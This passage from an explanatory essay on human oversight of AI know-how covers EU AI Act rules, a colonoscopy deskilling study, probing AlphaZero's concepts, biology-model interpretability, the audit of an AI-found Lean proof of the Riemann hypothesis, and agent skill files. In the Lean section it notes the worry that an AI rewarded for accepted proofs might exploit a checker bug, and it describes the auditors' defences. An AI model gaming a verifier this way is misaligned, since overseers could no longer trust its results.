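The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, handles planned changes in much the same way. It treats most medical AI that needs an outside body's approval as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the maker must prepare technical documentation, and must then keep it up to date. The documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data and the test results. If a system continues to learn after sale, it does not need a new assessment for changes that the maker specified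 in the documentation and that the first assessment covered. The maker must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence what the system learns later. For example, a model that sends certain patients to intensive care may help them survive, and the next version, trained on those outcomes, may then wrongly rate similar patients as low-risk.

Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. The Act requires reasons for the designers' choices, which is more than MYCIN's developers recorded, but it does not require a reason for each pattern the system has learned.

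### What happens to the doctor's own skill

Both systems of regulation rely heavily on the doctor using the device to notice when it is wrong. The skill this takes is mostly unwritten, and a study in Poland suggests that using the device may weaken it.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it. According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study covered four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, then randomly assigned colonoscopies to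 be done with or without it.

The researchers compared 1,443 patients whose doctors had worked without AI, either in the three months before it was introduced or in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that this share fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true decline could be quite small or considerably larger.

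Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. But the random assignment applied only after the AI arrived, so the patients, season or workload may have differed between the earlier and later periods. Adenoma detection depends heavily on who the patients are. Being 60 or older multiplied the odds of a detected adenoma by 3.6, while the later period multiplied them by 0.69. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

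Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully because they had grown used to a system that would alert them. In that case, their detection rate might recover quickly if they worked without AI for a while. The study cannot distinguish lost skill from less careful searching, and its conclusion refers cautiously to an effect on doctors' behaviour. More encouragingly, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study as a sign that doctors who use such systems keep learning.

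The way people work with a program may affect which of these happens. In 1993, Clancey wrote that he should have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find new cases it got wrong and explain why. An exercise like that gives students much more practice in the judgment they will need as overseers than doctors get from waiting for a mark to appear on the screen.

If doctors' skill does decline, a hospital has no manual to restore it from, and the doctors may not notice. Budzyń and colleagues could measure the change only because the four centres kept doing some colonoscopies without AI. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have no unaided detection rate to compare with the old one.

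## Chess and biology: recovering what a model discovered for itself

The pneumonia models learned from the records of patients whom doctors had treated, so their patterns partly reflected what doctors did. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without human examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started with the rules and a neural network with random weights, then learned by playing against itself. When a language model shows a surprising skill, somebody may have described that skill in its training text. AlphaZero had no training text, so if it has a chess idea that people lack, it must have discovered that idea itself. That makes it a clean test of how much people can recover of what a network has discovered from its weights.

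### How AlphaZero learned

For a position x, the network with weights θ computes two things:

(p, v) = f(x; θ)

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v is the expected result of the game. A search program uses both to explore likely continuations and usually chooses a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the weights to bring p closer to the search's choices and v closer to the games' actual results. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

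After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, a champion chess program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had written, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. Anyone could look up what each feature meant, but AlphaZero had no list of human-written features to consult.

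Some of AlphaZero's strength comes from search rather than from know-how stored in its weights. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, far fewer than Stockfish's 70 million but far more than any person could. A grandmaster who misses one of its moves may lack the idea behind it, or may be unable to calculate that far ahead.

### Probing for concepts that already have names

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They used linear probes, which are small formulas that try to predict a concept from a network's activations. Someone first has to define the concept as a function c of the position. For example, c might be 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The probe then takes the 16,384 activations z in one layer and computes

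g(z) = w · z + b

which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant b. Training picks the w and b that minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights in w)

The second term discourages the probe from using many activations at once. AlphaZero's own weights do not change. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers passed the score through the same curve that turned the pneumonia model's score into a probability.

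They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. For concepts with a range of values, they measured success by

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The researchers ran the same test on the raw board, on the untrained network and on random targets to check that the probe was detecting something AlphaZero had learned rather than computing the concept itself.

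The concepts came from Stockfish's features and from 116 functions that the researchers wrote. Many were readable in the trained network. The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall score, from the tenth layer onwards and after 64,000 training steps. Most concepts were barely readable until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then quickly became readable.

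The researchers also checked which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's own assessment of a position. The value of the pieces mattered from about 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only around 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached a similar view by studying games between earlier and later versions before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of what pieces were worth, and the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

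Retraining did not always produce a network that played the same way. In one well-known opening, experts consider two replies equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two strongly favoured the alternative. An overseer comparing these networks could see the difference in their play, but nothing in the training procedure would explain it.

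A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined, so an overseer can use it to check for abilities they have already listed but not to discover new ones. McGrath and colleagues found that most of their probes stopped improving by about the tenth of the 20 layers, and concluded that their concepts mainly covered the earlier layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another network that plays at grandmaster level, where their accuracy in reading human concepts reached 85 percent in early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper ones.

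A probe's result can also mislead. A low score may mean only that the network stores the concept in a form too complicated for a weighted sum to capture. A high score shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, or may be computing something else that usually accompanies the concept.

### Looking for concepts without names

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas that nobody had defined. They took two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, and collected positions where the two preferred different moves. An idea that distinguishes the two versions probably appeared late in training and is fairly advanced.

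For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a weaker line it had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers v, one for each activation in a layer, that scored the chosen line higher at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those along the rejected one. Of the lists v that satisfy the inequality, Schut and colleagues took the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, and they call it a concept vector. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. A concept vector resembles a probe's weights, but it is based on AlphaZero's own choices instead of a human definition.

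Many of these vectors described ideas that people already knew, or fitted only one position. To remove the useless ones, the researchers tested whether another network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected more positions in which it favoured the chosen line. Their student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students taught this way improved much more than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the vectors.

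The next filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns of activations that were common in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns common in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would have survived both filters. Because the novelty test compares games rather than players' knowledge, it could pass an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely have a chance to play.

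### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. In the first phase, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second phase, they saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would play. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

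| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes in the table are calculated from the counts, though the paper itself gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

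The experiment with people had no control group, although the researchers had earlier compared student networks taught with concept positions against others taught with random ones. Practice on any dozen AlphaZero puzzles might have helped the players just as much, because a player who has seen several strange solutions may start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players this experienced are less susceptible to it. Each player also studied different concepts, so no second player confirmed the result for any single concept.

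There are so few puzzles per concept that one puzzle changes a player's score on a concept by 25 points. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in that average) of 0.12. That seems too low, because with eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The improvement may still be more than chance, but the study is best read as a proof of concept, which is how the paper describes it.

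One puzzle illustrates what the players were trying to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first placed the bishop where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so a few moves later White could give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

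In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. The researchers suggested that both plans use the opponent's weaknesses to improve White's position over the long term, but they warned that this might not capture the idea and said the link between the puzzles was not obvious. Their method produces no written description of the concept, so the grandmasters learned from examples, much as laser builders learned by visiting a working machine. One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying the examples and two of four afterwards.

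This only partly recovers the knowledge for oversight. A grandmaster who has absorbed an idea may be able to judge whether AlphaZero is using it well, and other people can ask the grandmaster questions. But there is still no document to inspect or correct, and the grandmaster may have learned a slightly different idea that happens to give the same answers.

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for longer. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the outcomes in different parts of the board depended on one another. This measure was fairly steady until 2007, then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019, just after DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a top professional. It has since stayed above its old level, close to that of a strong Go program. Players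 now train with such programs every day, so they have probably picked up some of their style. But the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's victory, and there is no control group here either. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that newer models can explain their moves in English. Such explanations could help an overseer if somebody checked them against what the model actually computes.

### A clue to Alzheimer's disease

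Biologists hope to recover discoveries from models in the same way, and in one case this produced a finding that people could put into words. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with seven billion weights, on DNA sequences and the methyl groups attached to them, which are chemical marks that affect how genes work. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and a classifier built on Pleiades could use the fragments in a blood sample to predict whether a person had Alzheimer's disease, but its predictions came with no explanation.

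Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes the two companies' investigation. Probes showed that the model's last layer contained accurate information about both the methyl groups and the length of each fragment. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into distinct features, to find out which the classifier relied on. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's, and nobody had systematically studied fragment length in the disease.

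They tested the clue by building a much simpler model. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful when they resampled the data. They combined these 11 using logistic regression, trained the model on 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. For comparison, they built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cells the fragments came from.

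| Information used | AUC on the 25 people | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three, but with only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to tell whether it is better than methylation. The lower end of its interval, 0.56, is barely better than guessing. The combined model did no better than chance on Parkinson's patients, with an AUC of 0.51, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

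The test also doesn't show why fragment length predicts the disease. The cause may be something that Alzheimer's does to cells, or a difference in how the studies collected their samples or chose their patients. Goodfire acknowledges this and says that only laboratory experiments could establish a biological cause. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records was also real, but acting on it would have been dangerous. In January 2026 the companies were still testing the result in larger groups. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page already calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model, which is a strong claim to base on 25 test subjects.

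Researchers could put the Pleiades finding into words because fragment length already had a name and scientists could measure it. They had lacked a reason to think it mattered in Alzheimer's, much as the early laser builders could measure inductance but did not know it was critical. The chess concepts had no existing names for the researchers to use.

Goodfire took from Pleiades the idea of looking at fragment length and some likely thresholds, but the simple model's weights came from fitting it to patient data, so it is also not a translation of Pleiades. A doctor can read all 11 of the simple model's inputs, but approving it would give little evidence about whether the original classifier is safe to use, because that classifier may also rely on patterns that the simple model leaves out.

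### What a model learns may not be true of the world

Other researchers have obtained mixed results from models trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) catalogued 82,525 features in one of these models, Geneformer. About 52 percent matched an entry in databases of known biology. The rest might include discoveries, but they might also be noise, and the catalogue doesn't show which are which. The features contained little information about which genes control which.

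*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that the models' internal links between genes mostly reflected which genes are active together. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so a scientist who read these links as causes would often be wrong.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) is more optimistic. It traced 96,892 connections between features and found 1,142 pairs of biological topics that were linked in two models. That agreement makes the links less likely to be accidents of one network, but two models trained on similar data could still share a mistake.

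*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) went further and extracted a compact, reusable procedure from a single-cell model. The procedure concerns how blood cells develop, a subject biologists already know well, so they can check it against what they know. A procedure for something nobody understood would be more valuable but much harder to verify.

The amount of material is also a problem. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features from a protein model, each with a written description. At ten minutes per description, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to write them all. Agents running on the language model GPT-5 wrote them instead, so a biologist who relies on the descriptions is trusting a second model to explain the first.

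Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that these difficulties have a common cause. Interpretability explains the model, and the model may not have learned how the world works. They cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the paths of planets. The networks predicted accurately, but probes showed no sign that they had learned Newton's laws. If the networks did not learn these laws, better interpretability tools would not help a scientist extract them. Posner and colleagues therefore want developers to design training so that models learn reusable mechanisms.

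A result that disappoints a scientist can still be useful to an overseer. If a network predicts orbits without Newton's laws, the overseer has reason to distrust it on an unfamiliar solar system. There is also reason not to choose a drug target from a cell model that tracks genes that are merely active together. For most biology models, nobody has such a warning yet. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review published in November, says that researchers lack a clear picture of what these models have learned and where they fail. AI agents already use some of these models as tools, and the review says it is still unclear how an agent or a researcher should interpret their output.

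## The machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis: checked before it was understood

Mathematicians can sometimes find out quickly whether a model's output is right even when they cannot interpret it, which biologists usually cannot do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code with no paper to accompany it, and nobody had read it through. By the next day, other people had established that it was correct.

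In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points in the complex plane whose real part is ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number.

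*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement, whose timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simpler problem and steered the work towards the matching situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof only as code. He also had a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. That version began by explaining that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½.

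The proof is completely written down, like the compiled program whose owner has lost the source code, but nobody can yet explain how its steps lead to the result.

Mathematicians had a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they could explain it. Computer checking used to come after understanding. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people once had to translate proofs into code by hand, which took about 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that an AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), that proof followed a 1995 account of an argument that people already understood.

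### Checking 17 million lines without reading them

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A finished Lean proof spells out each step down to the basic rules of logic. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that does not follow from what came before. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, just as a person can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 without knowing how somebody found the factors. An auditor therefore has to trust the kernel, which is far smaller than the proof.

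The code might still assume something it should prove. Lean programmers can write "sorry" in place of a proof they mean to finish later, and *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that this word can stand in for a proof of any statement. To catch such gaps, an auditor can have Lean list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, on which a theorem depends. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, did this for the Riemann hypothesis and the four related theorems released with it. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

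The kernel might also have a fault. A week before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard discussed this risk in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One bug had already threatened Lean's reliability, and sceptics worried that an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted might exploit another. The usual defence is to run several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages, because a false proof would have to exploit a fault in every one. Rubinstein ran one such checker on the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations behind the five results, and it found no errors.

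The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November after similar checks. Two of their checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on an exported file that contained the proof steps but no executable code, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

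Such an audit needs large computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An auditor who relies on the developer's computer is not fully independent. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, and Rubinstein used his university's servers.

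### A valid proof of the wrong thing

No checker can tell whether a theorem means what people think it means. Somebody has to read its statement, along with the definitions that the statement uses. Lean's website gives a short definition of a prime number that shows what can go wrong:

n is prime if n > 1, and no k with 1 < k < n divides n

It then proves that every number above 1 has a prime factor. Suppose a programmer left the condition n > 1 out of the definition of a prime. The number 1 would then count as prime, since no k lies between 1 and 1 to divide it. The theorem would become trivial, because 1 would be a "prime" factor of every number. Every checker would accept this one-line proof, and the list of axioms would look normal. But a reader who saw only the theorem's name would believe that the programmer had proved something about actual primes.

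Some wrong statements are easier to catch. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem stated for all natural numbers. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous.

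People wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis years before anyone had a proof. It is in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and a programmer wrote in a note on Mathlib's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series* that it went in "just for fun". *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the wider project to put the zeta function into Lean. Number theorists have since examined the statement carefully. The people who wrote it did not know how a proof would go, so they could not have worded it to suit this one.

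The auditors still had to rule out a changed definition somewhere in Alpöge's 175,187 files. They wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that his theorem was exactly the same. People therefore had to inspect very little. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, identifies two short files that contain everything to be proved, and the other 175,185 files support them.

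Other theorems take much more reading. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof existed. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it too easy to prove.

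### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. It withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. If someone had translated the faulty step into Lean, Lean's kernel would have rejected it.

But Lean code did not always mean that a paper's main result had been checked. Buzzard compared the code with the papers and found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet systematically tested many of the papers, though he had no reason to think they would fail.

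A written argument can also differ from the formal one. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof. A mathematician who studied the written proof could therefore learn an argument that no computer had checked. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written argument.

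On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI by Alessandro Masullo. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it. Masullo's draft was legible, but it still contained errors that months of expert reading had not settled. Alpöge's proof was correct, although nobody could follow it.

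### What mathematicians still want

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying after the release, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Artan Sheshmani, a mathematician in Beijing, told Beijing Daily that anyone who knows a theorem is true can use its conclusion, but only someone who understands why it is true can try the same method on an unsolved problem (*167年难题迎来形式化验证 人类能否真正读懂它*, 2026). He hopes one day to stand at a blackboard and tell students what idea the 17 million lines contain.

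Proofs used to provide both kinds of knowledge because a person had to understand a problem to solve it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a common view among mathematicians that proofs were valued as a sign of understanding, and that they are a less reliable sign now that machines can produce them without understanding. He wants universities to credit new explanations as they have credited new proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants more emphasis on finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof".

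A machine's solution could even slow a field down. Tao (2026) warned in September that this might happen with the Navier–Stokes problem. He thought solving it would make little difference to weather forecasting, and that the problem was valuable largely because work on it could prepare the next advances. An AI-generated solution might settle the problem in a way that spoiled it for that purpose. The Riemann hypothesis will test this worry, since people now have to extract the ideas after the proof has been found.

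### What they have learned so far

Mathematicians have made some progress in understanding the proof in two weeks. On the first day, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people understood them and put this one last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He expected understanding it to take some time but noted that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge for help.

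*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first and hardest uses deep results from number theory to put an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. For any small number ε, and over ranges of x that start as far out as anyone likes, the sum stays below

x^(½ + 9ε)

The second step uses this limit to rule out zeros to the right of the line. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the sum's swings grow roughly like x^0.6. With ε = 0.01 the limit is x^0.59, which grows more slowly, so for large enough x the swings would exceed it. The same reasoning works for any real part above ½, with a smaller ε if necessary. The last step uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each remaining zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

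The second and third steps use methods that number theorists understand well, and the atlas's makers had a computer check them separately, assuming the first step holds. The first step contains most of what mathematicians want to learn. It builds chains of operations called theta lifts, and for a sum of length x, Claude suggested a chain about √x long. Alpöge said this suggestion in particular would astonish other mathematicians.

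Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, gives an idea of how much remains to be explained. It aims to explain the proof in the language of classical number theory. So far, it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in that language but does not fully prove any of them. The Lean code proves the theorem without such gaps, so the gaps are only in the explanation.

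The code has also become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition of about 300,000. The next day Rubinstein checked the shortest version, which had 794 files, and found its five theorems identical to the originals. An overseer comparing it with the original line by line would have found almost everything changed, but a program could confirm that both proved the same things. Nobody can do this with two neural networks without first stating exactly what both are supposed to do.

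The neuroscientist Tony Zador says in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found only familiar kinds of mathematics in the proof. Many people had expected it to need some deep new insight. Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of an early chess computer. That comparison may be premature while the first step is so poorly understood, and Zador notes that he is not a mathematician.

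### Why most know-how cannot be checked this way

The auditors didn't need to understand the proof because they had an exact specification, a statement that determines what counts as success in every possible case. Most practical know-how has no such specification. A shop could specify that its returns program must reject any claim made after day seven, and someone could use Lean, which can also verify ordinary programs, to prove that the program always does so. But the program would still depend on a clerk to look at the box and judge whether the item was damaged in transit. Nobody has a formal definition of transit damage, and a proof about the program would not cover her judgment.

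An exact specification can also fail to serve its purpose. Accuracy on the hospital records was an exact standard for the pneumonia models, and the asthma pattern met it. This mistake is like the faulty definition of a prime, but it is harder to fix because no formula based on those records could define which patients would have been safe at home, while any number theorist can add the missing condition n > 1. Similarly, a script in an agent's skill file can run without errors even though nobody has read it or said exactly what it should do.

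Even a perfect specification may not be enough. The rules of chess are exact, so "this move does not lose" is a precise statement. But for most positions, proving it would mean working through far more continuations than any computer can. Nobody could prove that AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre did not lose, so the grandmasters had to judge it by other means.

Overseers can still use the method on the parts of a job that have an exact description. For example, a shop might let a neural network recommend refunds but pass every recommendation through a short program that caps it at the purchase price. Someone could prove that the program never pays more than that, whatever the network recommends. The proof would not show whether a particular customer deserved the refund.

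## Skill files that agents write for themselves

A computer cannot check most skill files as it checked the proof, but an overseer can read them because they are mostly ordinary sentences. Of all the places where an agent keeps know-how, a skill file is the most like the returns manual. How much this readability helps oversight depends on whether anybody reads the files and whether agents do what the files lead a reader to expect.

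### What a skill file contains

Anthropic released its Agent Skills format in late 2025, and agents from several other developers now use it. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill in this format is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, in up to 1,024 characters, followed by the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. According to *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which presents a library of skills for research, authors write the instructions for an agent rather than a human reader.

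A shop's skill might have the description "Decide claims for damaged items. Use when a customer reports damage on arrival." Its instructions would include the seven-day rule, and a script could count the days since delivery.

The agent loads skills in stages. At the start of a session, it receives only their names and descriptions, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). When a request seems to match a description, the agent loads that skill's instructions, and it opens the scripts and reference documents only if it needs them. An agent with 200 skills starts with about 20,000 tokens of names and descriptions. If each skill's instructions were 2,000 tokens long, loading them all would take 400,000 tokens.

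Under this arrangement, a correct rule can go unused. If the shop's description did not mention damage, the agent might decide a claim without opening the file with the seven-day limit. Someone investigating the mistake would need a record of which files the agent had loaded.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agents' skills, define a skill as four things:

S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure, T is the test for whether the work is finished, and R is the interface, which consists of the skill's name, inputs and outputs. For the returns skill, T might check whether the agent has decided the claim or passed it to a clerk. Many skill files don't state T separately, so the agent may treat the last step as the end of the job.

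### How agents write skills from their own runs

The practice goes back to Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent. According to Jiang and colleagues, one part of the system proposed increasingly difficult tasks, so the agent kept finding new routines to save.

Newer agents do the same with written procedures. Suppose a shop's agent handles thirty claims for broken glass and keeps having to ask for a photograph of the packaging. It could draft an instruction to request the photograph first, try it on the next few claims, and save it in a file if the claims go more smoothly. Later it might delete the file, or revise it because the shop has changed its packaging.

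Systems vary widely in how they check a drafted skill before saving it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviews 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time. Some systems run code through tests with known answers. Others have a language model grade a written procedure. Short written lessons often get only an indirect check, through the agent's later results. Li treats the library as a learning system because each edit changes what future agents do. Since the library is text, developers can compare versions and restore an old one. They lose that option if they train the skill into the model's weights and discard the file.

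### Does it matter who wrote the skill?

Early results favoured human authors. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which skills that people had selected and edited raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points.

The difference may depend more on whether a skill was tested than on who wrote it. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) compares skills for financial analysis. Agents had to write a skill, reload it and apply it within a single episode of 12 turns, and these skills did worse than documents and programs that people had tested beforehand. In a smaller follow-up without a limit on document length, agents scored slightly higher with their own skills than with none, by 0.039 on the benchmark. Neither experiment let agents build up skills over many tasks and keep the ones that worked, as Voyager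 did.

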